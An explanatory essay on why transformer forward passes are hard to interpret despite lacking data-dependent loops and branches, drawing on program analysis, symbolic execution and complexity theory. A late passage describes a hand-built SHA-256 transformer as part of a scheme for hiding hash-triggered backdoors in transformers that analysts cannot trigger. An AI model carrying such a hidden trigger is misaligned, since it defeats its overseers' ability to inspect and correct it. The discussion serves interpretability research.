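# Why a transformer's forward pass is hard to analyze although it has no loops or branches

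## The forward pass as a program, and the argument that it should be easy to read

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. One run of a transformer, called a forward pass, takes the text so far as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The pass is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and the order of the operations does not depend on what the text says. Anyone with a copy of the network can print every number in the calculation, but explaining how those numbers produce a sensible prediction is much harder. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to do so.

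Programmers who study compiled software would call such a calculation straight-line code, and they usually regard straight-line code as the easy case.

### Instructions, branches and loops

A programmer writes source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of numbers that encode instructions for the processor. An instruction does one small thing: it adds two numbers, copies a value from memory, or makes the processor jump to another place in the file. Without a jump, the processor simply takes the next instruction in line. Here is a short program in source form:

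```
months = 0
while debt > 0:
    if debt > 1000: debt = debt + 20
    debt = debt - 100
    months = months + 1
```

The program counts the months someone needs to clear a debt at 100 a month, with a fee of 20 in any month that starts above 1,000. The `while` line makes a loop, which is code that the computer repeats. The `if` line makes a branch, a point where a value computed at run time decides which instructions run next. The test at the top of the loop is also a branch, since it decides whether to repeat the loop or exit. For a debt of 250, the computer runs the loop three times and never charges the fee. For 1,100, it runs the loop twelve times and charges the fee in the first two. Control flow is the order in which a program's instructions run, including which ones the computer skips or repeats.

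The last two lines always run together in the same order, so they form a straight-line block. Analysts draw a program as a control-flow graph, whose nodes are such blocks and whose arrows are the possible jumps between them. The graph of the debt program has six nodes: the first line, the test for remaining debt, the test against 1,000, the fee, the last two lines, and the exit. Two arrows leave each test, and one arrow runs from the last two lines back to the test for remaining debt. The graph of straight-line code has only one node.

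A compiler can remove a loop that runs a fixed number of times. If the second line were "repeat 12 times", the compiler could write out the body twelve times in a row, which programmers call unrolling. It can't unroll the `while` loop this way, because the number of rounds depends on the debt.

### The steps of a forward pass

In *Transformers for software engineers*, Nelson Elhage, who was then reverse-engineering transformers at the AI company Anthropic, wrote out the forward pass as a Rust program. Transformers vary in size by orders of magnitude, and the program uses the sizes of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020.

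The program starts with a table, the embedding, which holds a vector of 12,288 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It looks up each token of the prompt and copies its vector. The copy is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it instead of overwriting it.

In Elhage's account, components can only read from the residual stream and write to it. A component reads by taking the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. The resulting number measures how far the stream points in that vector's direction. A component writes by adding a vector to the stream. The stream's 12,288 entries need not mean anything individually. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a noun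 being plural, and it usually corresponds to a direction in the stream. Elhage suspects that transformers store far more features than the stream has entries, which introduces some noise. This is called superposition.

After the embedding, the program runs 96 layers, each with attention heads first and neurons second. Each layer has 96 attention heads, which are the only components that carry information from one token position to another, for instance from a name to a later "she". At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices of its own to get three vectors of 128 numbers each, called the query, the key and the value. For a given position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A function called softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using those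 weights and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix to expand it back to 12,288 numbers, which the program adds to the stream.

The second half of the layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, consists of 49,152 neurons, which work on one position at a time. Each neuron has a direction *r* that it reads and a direction *w* that it writes. If *x* is the residual stream, the neuron computes

*z* = *r* · *x*,  *a* = *f*(*z*),

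and adds *a* times *w* to the stream. The function *f* is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone; many models use a smoother relative of it. Suppose the stream had just two entries, *x* = (3, −1), and a neuron had *r* = (1, 2) and *w* = (0, 5). Then *z* = 3 − 2 = 1, ReLU leaves the 1 as it is, and the stream becomes (3, 4). With *x* = (1, −1), *z* would be −1, ReLU would give 0, and the neuron would add nothing. Elhage calls the work of a single neuron almost trivial and puts all the complexity of an MLP layer down to the sum of so many.

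After the last layer, the program computes the 50,000 output scores by taking the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector for each entry in the vocabulary. Elhage's version omits information about word order, a rescaling step called layer normalization, and some constant offsets. In real transformers, these parts add more arithmetic of the same sort but no jumps. A separate program chooses a token from the scores, appends it to the text, and starts the next forward pass.

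### Why the loops in the source code are harmless

Elhage's source code loops over the layers, the heads and neurons in each layer, the token positions and, inside each head, all positions up to the current one. But the number of iterations of every loop is known before the computation starts. The architecture fixes 96 layers, with 96 heads and 49,152 neurons in each, and the length of the prompt fixes the rest. On a prompt of ten tokens, each head computes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 scores, whichever ten tokens they are. A compiler given the architecture and the prompt length could therefore write out the whole forward pass as one long list of additions, multiplications and a few other fixed functions.

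*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), a textbook on proving properties of networks, makes the same point about recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sentence word by word. Their loop runs once per word, so the number of rounds is known before the network runs, whereas in ordinary programs it can be a complicated function of the input. The book also distinguishes the control-flow graph from the data-flow graph, in which an arrow means only that one operation needs the result of another. An unrolled forward pass has a control-flow graph of one node but an enormous data-flow graph.

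*Torch.fx* (Reed, DeVito and colleagues, 2021) describes a tracer for PyTorch, the library in which many researchers write their networks. The tracer runs the network's source code once with stand-ins that contain no numbers, and it records each operation on them. It records a loop over the layers as the operations of one layer after another. At an `if` that depends on a stand-in's value, the tracer stops with an error because there is no value to check. The tool is therefore a rough test for data-dependent branches, and the paper counts transformers among the networks that can be written as a flat sequence of operations, apart from the loop that generates text. RASP, a small programming language modeled on the transformer, allows only straight-line programs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) attributes this restriction to the transformer's constant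 number of layers, which prevents it from directly simulating an arbitrary number of loop iterations.

### Network parameters as a program binary

A network's parameters are the numbers learned in training: the embedding table, the matrices of the attention heads, and the directions that neurons read and write. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Chris Olah compared them to a compiled program that runs on an exotic virtual machine (a program that executes other programs). The note matches the two sides of the comparison as follows.

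| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations (the numbers computed during a run) |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew a similar parallel when he wrote, in a passage that Willison (2022) quoted, that training "compiles the dataset into the binary". Elhage draws the parallel slightly differently, treating the layers as the instructions and the parameters as the operands, the numbers on which the instructions act.

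Olah took the comparison as grounds for hope, since people do eventually understand binaries as large as an operating system. A network has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by going through them, but its parameters, like code, are a finite description of what it does. Olah still expected interpretability to be at least as difficult as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. In the note, the obstacle is memory and has little to do with control flow. Reverse engineers must work out which stretches of memory belong together as one variable and what each variable represents, because they can't understand an instruction like `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` are. Olah thought a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but found the idea of a program whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables terrifying.

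Professional practice partly supports this. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* presents Neel Nanda's notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering. According to these notes, turning a binary into a readable list of instructions is easy, and the work is in understanding the list. Software usually represents its inputs in standard ways that an expert recognizes, whereas finding the representations is a large part of the work of analyzing a network. One of Yona's examples also suggests that branches can help the analyst. To find the code in Photoshop that checks a serial number, one enters a wrong number, pauses the program when the error message appears, and looks at which functions led there. The method works because the error code runs only when something has gone wrong. In a forward pass every instruction runs every time,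 so the analyst learns nothing from the mere fact that one of them ran.

### The argument in premises

The case for expecting forward passes to be readable goes like this:

1. A forward pass contains no loops or branches that depend on the data.
2. Code without such loops and branches is the easy case for analysis.
3. Therefore forward passes should be easy to analyze.

This argument is a reconstruction from several people's claims. Reed and colleagues come closest to asserting both premises together, but they conclude that tools for processing networks become simpler to write. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to the conclusion. It claims that synchronous matrix operations are by far the easiest to understand of all known ways to build general intelligence. The essay compares digital networks with brain-like systems whose units fire at different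 times, or whose connection strengths are hard even to measure, and it does not mention the absence of branches. It also predicts that any model able to predict text as well as a transformer would be hard to interpret at first, because human writing covers so much.

The weak point of the argument is the word "easy", which Reed and colleagues use in a specific sense. Suppose an engineer wants to know the size of every array in a program before running it. If a loop joins an array to itself on each round, the array doubles every time, and no analysis can give its final size without the number of rounds. In a program without control flow, going through the operations once, in order, is enough to determine nearly all the sizes. Estimating running time and memory and converting a network to lower-precision numbers are easy in the same sense. In all these tasks, the question is already stated exactly,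 and a mechanical procedure can answer it.

In the argument's conclusion, "easy to analyze" would have to mean that a person can tell what algorithm the network carries out and can predict from this how it will behave on new inputs. A network can be simple in the engineer's sense and still be hard to analyze in this one. Reed and colleagues' tracer reduces ResNet-50, an image classifier, to 445 operations, compared with 2,614 in an older format that keeps control flow. Those 445 operations give the full order of the calculation, but they don't show how the network tells a cat from a dog, which depends on the millions of parameters they use. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) similarly reports that its authors knew nobody who felt they understood how such networks process images, even though a few screens of code are enough to build one that recognizes images about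 as well as people do.

Olah's table pairs a transformer's architecture with the virtual machine and its parameters with the binary. The absence of branches is a property of the architecture, but researchers want to read the parameters. Two transformers of the same size, one trained on a large library and one filled with random numbers, run the same instructions on prompts of equal length. Premise 1 is equally true of both, so it is not enough by itself to infer anything about what the trained one has learned.

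A loop-free program can also encode a complicated procedure. If nobody's debt exceeds 10,000, the debt program never needs more than 123 rounds, so a compiler could write out 123 copies of its body and replace both tests with arithmetic. A processor can compare two numbers and record the answer as 1 or 0 without jumping. Each copy would then always add a fee of 20 times the answer to "is the debt above 1,000?", and would multiply all its changes to the debt and the month count by 1 while debt remains and by 0 afterwards. Few people would find the resulting straight-line code clearer than the five lines above. The LessWrong user kh made the general point in *kh's shortform* in March 2026, using Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Any Turing machine with a limit on its running time can be unrolled into a fixed circuit. The content of tape cell 13 at step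 42 is then formally the same variable on every input, but its meaning in the original program can be quite different from one input to another. On this view, a system that handles many kinds of problems might determine only during the run which questions it needs to answer, though kh was not sure that a single forward pass is sophisticated enough for that.

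## In what sense straight-line code is easy for program analysts

In *equivalence of program segments*, Holmer (1992) asked an online forum for compiler writers how to prove that two pieces of assembly code (the readable form of a binary's instructions) always have the same effect. He had "no problems with straight-line code" and could handle branches by treating every route through the code as a separate case, but a loop gave him infinitely many cases.

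### Questions that straight-line code settles

Some questions about a program become trivial when it has no jumps:

| Question | Straight-line code | Branches but no loops | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which instruction runs next? | The next one in the list | Depends on a test | Depends on a test |
| Does the program end? | Yes | Yes | No method can tell for every program |
| Which assignment supplies a variable's value? | The last one before the point of use | One of several | One of several, perhaps from an earlier round |

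In real binaries, even the first question can be hard. *No Bit Left Behind*, a 2026 paper on tools that modify a program without its source code, explains that such a tool must decide whether each byte belongs to an instruction and which blocks can run after each block. Some jumps go to an address the program computes as it runs, so the tool may be unable to list the possible targets. Recovering the complete control-flow graph is undecidable in general, so no procedure gets it right for every program. If the tool misses an arrow in the graph, the modified program works until execution reaches that arrow and then fails.

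Before a compiler can safely rearrange code, it needs to know which assignment supplies the value each time a variable is used. *Efficiently Computing Static Single Assignment Form and the Control Dependence Graph* (Cytron, Ferrante and colleagues, 1991) begins with a straight-line example, V = 4, A = V + 5, V = 6, B = V + 7. The compiler gives each assignment to V its own name, V₁ = 4 and V₂ = 6, so that A clearly uses V₁ and B uses V₂. If an `if` instead sets V to 4 on one branch and 6 on the other, the code after it could receive either value. The compiler then adds an artificial assignment, V₃ = φ(V₁, V₂), where the branches meet, and V₃ takes the value from whichever branch ran.

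Values in memory are an exception, even in straight-line code. One of Holmer's examples stores a sum at address r4 + 8 and then loads a value from address r6 − 4, where r4 and r6 are numbers held in the processor. If r4 is 100 and r6 is 112, both addresses are 108 and the load returns the new sum. For most other numbers, it returns an older value. Holmer left this problem aside. It hardly arises in the forward pass described above, where the only address that depends on the input is that of the row read from the embedding table, which the pass never writes to.

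### What loops cost

If the fee in the debt program were 120 instead of 20, any debt above 1,000 would grow by 20 a month and the loop would never end. A reader can see this in a five-line program, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it ends.

To prove something about a loop for any number of rounds, an analyst needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the loop's test. With the original fee and a positive starting debt, "debt is greater than −100" is an invariant. It is true at the start, and it stays true after each round because a round begins only if the debt is positive and lowers it by at most 100. When the loop exits, the debt is also zero or less, so the borrower has overpaid by less than 100. "Months is at least 0" is also an invariant, but it doesn't help with this proof.

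The difficult part is finding a strong enough invariant. Lopes and Monteiro report in *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs* that the leading verification tools of the time could not prove the equivalence of most programs with loops because they failed to find one. Their method replaces a loop with a formula for each variable's value after *n* rounds. For instance, a counter that starts at 0 and grows by 1 each round becomes *n*. Without loops, the program has only finitely many routes, and a simple algorithm can check them all. But finding such formulas is undecidable in general.

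Compilers often compute an approximate answer by repetition. To find out which variables are constant, a compiler can start by assuming that all of them are, then correct its assumptions until nothing changes, a state called a fixed point. In the debt program, `months` first looks like the constant 0. After one pass it could also be 1, so the compiler drops the assumption that `months` is constant and makes another pass to see what else this affects. In straight-line code, one pass through the instructions is enough.

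### Running a program on symbols

Holmer's method for straight-line code was symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs, so that the results are formulas. King's *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (1976) described the technique and a system for it built at IBM. The example below applies it to five instructions with inputs *a*, *b* and *c*; the first four follow an example of King's.

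| Instruction | Value in symbols |
|---|---|
| x = a + b | *a* + *b* |
| y = b + c | *b* + *c* |
| z = x + y | *a* + 2*b* + *c* |
| z = z − b | *a* + *b* + *c* |
| w = x − y | *a* − *c* |

If the program returns z and w, the formulas *a* + *b* + *c* and *a* − *c* describe its complete behavior. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, both the formulas and an ordinary run give 9 and −4. King pointed out that running a program on symbols and then inserting numbers always gives the same result as running it on those numbers. He assumed whole numbers of unlimited size. With rounded decimals, as in a neural network, simplifying *x* + *y* − *b* can change the last digits, so an analyst who wants exact results has to leave more of the formula unsimplified.

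King wrote that a single symbolic execution is enough to check every run of a program whose control flow doesn't depend on its inputs. To compare two such programs, Holmer rewrote their formulas in a standard form and looked for a match.

### Exact formulas that explain little

In the example above, the formulas are clearer than the code. That is not always so:

```
p = 299 * a
q = 587 * b
s = 114 * c
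t = p + q
out = t + s
```

Symbolic execution gives *out* = 299*a* + 587*b* + 114*c*, which is correct for every input. A television engineer may recognize these as the weights of red, green and blue in the brightness of a color. Someone who doesn't recognize them can still compute every output without learning that the program concerns color, because that depends on where the inputs come from and how someone uses the result. A neuron in a transformer starts with the same kind of weighted sum, but with 12,288 terms and inputs that nobody has labeled.

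King noticed a similar gap when he compared symbolic execution with proofs of correctness. The programming language determines the formulas that symbolic execution produces. But to prove a program correct, someone must also state what it is supposed to do, which comes from the problem it is meant to solve. For this reason, he expected symbolic testing to be useful sooner than full proofs.

Formulas can also become too long to read. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that sets x to an input *s* and then runs `x = x + x` three times. Written out in full, the result contains *s* eight times, and each further `x = x + x` doubles the length. The usual remedy is to store each intermediate expression once and refer back to it, which keeps the formula about as long as the program. For a forward pass, this would reproduce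 the data-flow graph. An exact formula for each output score therefore exists, but writing it this way adds nothing to what researchers already have.

### How branches multiply the cases

At an `if`, a symbolic executor checks whether the conditions it has collected decide the test. If they don't, it splits into two copies. One adds the condition that the test is true, and the other that it is false. King tried this on a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. For a list of five elements, the executor found eleven cases, five in which the number is in the list and six for the gaps before, between and after the elements. When he made the length of the list a symbol as well, the number of cases became infinite.

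A program with *n* independent branches in a row can have 2ⁿ paths, or routes through it. Analysts call this path explosion. A seven-line program by Avgerinos and colleagues counts the Bs in a 100-character string and has a bug that appears if the count is exactly 75. One string with 75 Bs and one with none are enough to run every line. But the program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, and only about one in four million of them reaches the bug. Four existing tools failed to find the bug within an hour.

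### Turning an "if" into data

In *Conversion of Control Dependence to Data Dependence*, Allen, Kennedy and colleagues (1983) wanted to translate ordinary programs for machines that apply one operation to many numbers at once. Their translator already tracked data dependence, where one statement computes a value that another needs, but it could not easily handle control dependence, where one statement can prevent another from running. They therefore removed the jumps, as in the branch-free debt program above, and made the outcome of each test an extra input to the statements it controls. Compiler writers call this if-conversion.

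Take `if x < 0: x = 0 else: x = 5`. A compiler can rewrite it as two instructions that always run:

```
p = (x < 0)
x = select(p, 0, 5)
```

Here select(*p*, *u*, *v*) equals *u* if *p* is true and *v* otherwise. The program now has one path, and the decision has become an ordinary value.

Path merging does the same inside a symbolic executor. *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution* (Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues, 2012) uses this same `if`. Given an input *X*, the executor reaches the end in two states, one where x is 0 and *X* < 0, and one where x is 5 and *X* ≥ 0. It can merge them into a single state where x is select(*X* < 0, 0, 5) without losing information.

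Merging the paths can make later branches harder to analyze. Suppose the next lines are `y = x + 1` and `if y > 3`. On separate paths, y is 1 or 6, and the executor only has to compare that number with 3. In the merged state, it has to determine whether select(*X* < 0, 0, 5) + 1 can exceed 3, so it calls a solver, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a formula. Avgerinos and colleagues note that the solver may still have to consider exponentially many paths internally, although the executor passes it only one formula.

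### Fewer paths and harder formulas

Kuznetsov and colleagues found that merging everything can make an analysis slower, so they merged selectively. In a simplified version of `echo`, a Unix command that prints its arguments, the option `-n` changes two variables. One holds the number of the next argument to print, and the program tests it in every round of a loop. If the executor merges states that differ in this variable, it must call the solver for every test. The other variable records whether to end with a line break, and the program tests it only once. Merging states that differ only there saves more work than it causes. The researchers estimate that, on a collection of standard Unix utilities, the selective method explored up to 11 orders of magnitude more paths in an hour than the same tool without merging. On 14 utilities, it explored fewer paths.

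Avgerinos and colleagues merged more aggressively, wherever a stretch of code contained nothing awkward such as a call to the operating system. They ran their tool for 30 minutes on each of 1,023 programs from the Linux distribution Debian, with and without merging:

| | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|
| New paths for each path explored (average) | 13 | 4.6 |
| Share of time spent in the solver | 19% | 63% |
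| Analyses that ran out of time | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Code covered (average) | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Bugs found | 76 | 148 |

Coverage rose for 446 programs and fell for 206. In a separate test on 86 utilities, it fell for only three, and on those three the solver took more than 90% of the time. In shorter runs, merging beat the path-by-path method only when the tool stored each repeated expression in a formula just once, and it did worse otherwise.

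Merging paths removes branches but makes the formula harder to solve. It is often still worthwhile, because many paths differ in ways that don't matter. The program that counts Bs has 2¹⁰⁰ paths but only 101 possible counts. After merging, the count is a sum of 100 terms of the form select(character is B, 1, 0), and the tool took 47 seconds to find an input with a count of 75. Merging helps less when later steps keep using the merged values, as they do in a forward pass. A forward pass also has only one path, so merging can't reduce the number of paths.

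### What remains hard in binaries

Decompilers are programs that turn a binary back into source code. *Decaf* (2026) traces most modern ones to a 1994 dissertation by Cifuentes. Three of the stages she described are still central: recovering the control-flow graph, turning it into `if` and `while` statements, and working out variable types, such as whether a number is an amount or an address. Straight-line code makes the first two stages trivial, but the third remains necessary. *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025) still calls type recovery technically challenging and trains a neural network to predict the types.

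Compilers discard this information because the processor doesn't need it. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), a review of 66 studies, lists variable types, function boundaries and control structures among the losses. The survey *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional decompilers preserve what the program does fairly well, but their output lacks the original variable names and is hard to read. Language models can supply plausible names and cleaner code, but they may subtly change what the program does.

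Kohli and colleagues also tested the leading language-model methods on 45,000 samples. Removing the original names from the binaries mainly made the recovered code less readable, while aggressive compiler optimization lowered the methods' performance. Such optimization removes some jumps by unrolling loops and copying a function's code into the places that call it. It also rearranges code in many other ways, and the survey does not separate their effects.

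## Proofs that loop-free computations can still be hard to analyze

Symbolic execution only partly supports premise 2, that code without data-dependent loops and branches is the easy case. To compare two programs, Holmer had to decide whether two different-looking formulas always give the same number. Theorems from the early 1980s show that this step can be extremely hard, even for programs built from very simple instructions.

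The theorems measure difficulty against satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true, for example (*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*). With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and every known method takes exponentially long on some formulas. A method is called fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for satisfiability. It is NP-complete if there is also a fast method for checking a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

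### Doubling, halving and adding

*The Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Simple Loop-Free Programs* (Ibarra and Leininger, 1982) considers programs with one input/output variable and one auxiliary variable. Their instructions can only double a variable, halve it, or add one variable to the other. Deciding whether two such programs always give the same output is NP-hard.

Without halving, the problem would be trivial. Each program would multiply its input by a fixed number, and running both on the input 1 would give those numbers. But halving rounds down, so 6 and 7 both become 3, and doubling then turns 3 into 6. Although both instructions run on every input, together they leave an even number unchanged and subtract 1 from an odd one.

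The companion paper, *Straight-Line Programs with One Input Variable* (Ibarra and Leininger, 1982), considers programs that use addition, subtraction, multiplication and rounded division on integers of unlimited size. For programs with two inputs, no procedure can decide in every case whether the output is 0 for all inputs, just as no procedure can decide in every case whether a loop ends.

Rounded division lets a program test whether a number is 0 without a branch. For any integer *p*, the quotient 1 / (1 + *p*²), rounded down, is 1 if *p* is 0 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a program computes *p* = *x*² − 2*y*² − 1 and outputs this quotient. It outputs 0 for most inputs but 1 for *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, because 9 − 8 − 1 = 0. Proving that a program of this form always outputs 0 means proving that the equation *p* = 0 has no whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that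 no procedure can settle this question for all such equations if they may have any number of unknowns. Ibarra and Leininger's result holds even for programs with only two inputs.

We can check whether two programs with one input each are equivalent by running both on every integer up to 2 to the power of 2^(λ*r*²) in size, where *r* is the length of the longer program and λ is a constant. This is useless in practice, because the bound would have 309 digits even if λ*r*² were only 10.

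This kind of undecidability doesn't apply to a forward pass, which stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits. There are also only finitely many prompts of a given length, so a computer could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

### Why random testing works for polynomials

Other straight-line programs are much easier to compare. *Probabilistic Algorithms for Deciding Equivalence of Straight-Line Programs* (Ibarra and Moran, 1983) studies programs that use only the constant 1, addition, subtraction and multiplication, so each output is a polynomial in the inputs. Multiplying out the polynomials of two programs would show whether they match, but this can take exponentially long. Running both programs on random inputs is faster and almost always gives the right answer.

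Random testing works because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero at relatively few points. Suppose the outputs of two programs differ by *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6, which equals (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). The programs agree only when *x* is 1, 2 or 3. If a tester draws *x* at random from the whole numbers from 1 to 600, the chance of missing the difference is 1 in 200.

In general, suppose there are *t* inputs and the degree, the highest total power in any term, is *d*. If the tester draws each input from *k* possible values, with *k* greater than *d*, at least (*k* − *d*)ᵗ of the *k*ᵗ combinations expose a difference. For *k* = 2*td*, this is at least half of them, so the chance of missing a difference in twenty random tests is less than one in a million. The degree can double with every multiplication, and the numbers can become enormous, so Ibarra and Moran's algorithm keeps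 only the remainders after division by a randomly chosen number.

The method fails when inputs can take only a few values. Consider

(*a* + *b* − *ab*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The polynomial (*a* + *b* − *ab*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) is 0 whenever *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, but it is −2 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, its three factors mean "*a* or *b*", "not *a*" and "not *b*", which can't all be true. Any logical formula can become a short straight-line program in this way, and the program outputs 0 for all inputs of 0 and 1 exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. Ibarra and Moran proved that, for any fixed finite set of at least two integers, recognizing programs that output 0 for all inputs from that set is NP-hard.

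They also proved that the problem can be hard over finite fields, which are finite number systems with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and that its difficulty depends on the field's size. For a program of *r* instructions, random testing works over a suitable field with 2<sup>*r*</sup> elements, but finding an input with a nonzero output is NP-complete if the field has only about 2<sup>√*r*</sup> elements.

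A forward pass gets little help from the theorem about polynomials. Its inputs come from a finite vocabulary, and functions such as ReLU are not polynomials. Three neurons are enough to compute

ReLU(*x* − 4) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 5) + ReLU(*x* − 6),

which rises from 0 at *x* = 4 to 1 at *x* = 5 and is back at 0 from *x* = 6 onward. If two networks differ only by this peak, tests with random numbers between 0 and a million will almost certainly miss it.

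### Addition in disguise

An analyst usually has only one program and wants to find a simpler description of it. The following identity holds for all whole numbers *x* and *y* that are not negative:

*x* + *y* = (*x* xor *y*) + 2(*x* and *y*)

Both operations on the right compare numbers in binary, digit by digit. Xor writes a 1 where the digits differ, and "and" writes a 1 where both digits are 1. For *x* = 5 and *y* = 3:

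| | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 101 | 5 |
| *y* | 011 | 3 |
| *x* xor *y* | 110 | 6 |
| *x* and *y* | 001 | 1 |

The right-hand side is 6 + 2 · 1 = 8, as it should be. The identity describes ordinary column addition. Xor adds each column without carrying, "and" marks the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one column to the left.

Programmers use identities like this one to disguise simple operations from reverse engineers. The right-hand side still contains an addition, so they can apply the identity again, or use other identities to replace the xor and the "and". A single addition can grow into dozens of instructions with no jumps. Symbolic execution returns a correct formula, but with the same dozens of operations. School algebra doesn't simplify the formula because it doesn't cover xor. Someone who suspects that the code adds two numbers can test this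 on a few inputs, but the formula gives little reason to suspect it.

### SHA-256 as a transformer

SHA-256 is a public standard that turns a message into a 256-bit string, called its hash. It processes the message in 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in 64 rounds of additions, shifts and logical operations. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the content, so the calculation for a one-block message can be written out as code without loops or branches.

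The hash function's instructions are public, and computing a hash takes a fraction of a second. Nobody has published a practical way to find a message that produces a given hash. If the message is too unpredictable to guess, trying candidates would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. No theorem rules out a faster method, so confidence that the problem is hard rests on more than twenty years of failed attacks.

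A transformer can do the same calculation. The blog post *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes one whose author set the weights directly instead of training it. Each token position holds one bit of the input, and entries of the residual stream serve as named variables. Attention moves bits between positions, and neurons compute logical operations. For instance, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 only if *a* and *b* are both 1, and ReLU(1 − *a*) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

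The adder in this network repeatedly applies the identity for disguised addition. It replaces the two numbers with their xor and their doubled "and", which have the same sum, until no carries remain. For 5 and 3, the pairs are (6, 2), (4, 4), (0, 8) and (8, 0). An ordinary program could then stop, but the layers can't test whether any carries are left. The network therefore repeats the step 32 times, which is enough for any two 32-bit numbers, and in most rounds it adds zeros.

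The complete calculation fills 26,000 lines of Python. For the message "hello world", it gives the same hash as Python's standard library. Unlike a language model, the network lets positions attend to later positions, which it needs in order to shift bits to the left. The post doesn't discuss this difference, but it is in the code. A separate program has to convert the text to binary and pad it to 512 bits.

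The network is part of a scheme for hiding backdoors in transformers. A backdoored network could, for example, change its behavior only when the hash of the prompt equals a stored value. An analyst might find this rule in the weights, understand every step of it, and still be unable to find a prompt that triggers it.

### Questions about a network's inputs

Researchers have also proved hardness results about neural networks themselves. Verification means checking whether any input in a given range can lead to an output defined as unsafe. For example, an engineer might want to know whether small changes to the pixels in an image of a stop sign can make a network read it as a different sign. Katz and others proved in 2017 that answering such questions exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, a result cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026).

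The logic in the SHA-256 network suggests why. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, neurons can evaluate any logical formula, so checking whether the output can be 1 is the same as checking whether the formula is satisfiable. The problem is also NP-complete. Once it is known which neurons are at zero, only linear inequalities remain, and a computer can solve those quickly, but there can be exponentially many patterns of zero and nonzero neurons.

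*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of model, decision diagrams and perceptrons. All three take a list of 0s and 1s and output yes or no. A decision diagram consists entirely of branches. Each node tests one input, the result determines which of two nodes comes next, and no path tests the same input twice. A perceptron computes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold.

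| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs change the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some *k* or fewer inputs settle the answer? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

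A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly.

On all four questions, the decision diagram, which is made of branches, is easier to analyze than the ReLU network, the reverse of what we would expect from premise 2. However, the comparison measures difficulty relative to the size of the model, and a decision diagram may have to be far larger than a network to compute the same function. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim their measure is the right definition of interpretability. The counting result for perceptrons is still striking, because a perceptron does little more than a single neuron.

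### Questions about circuits

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for circuits, parts of a network that produce a particular behavior. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) treat a circuit as a set of neurons and the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if the network still gives the same output with all other neurons deleted. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, even for a single known input.

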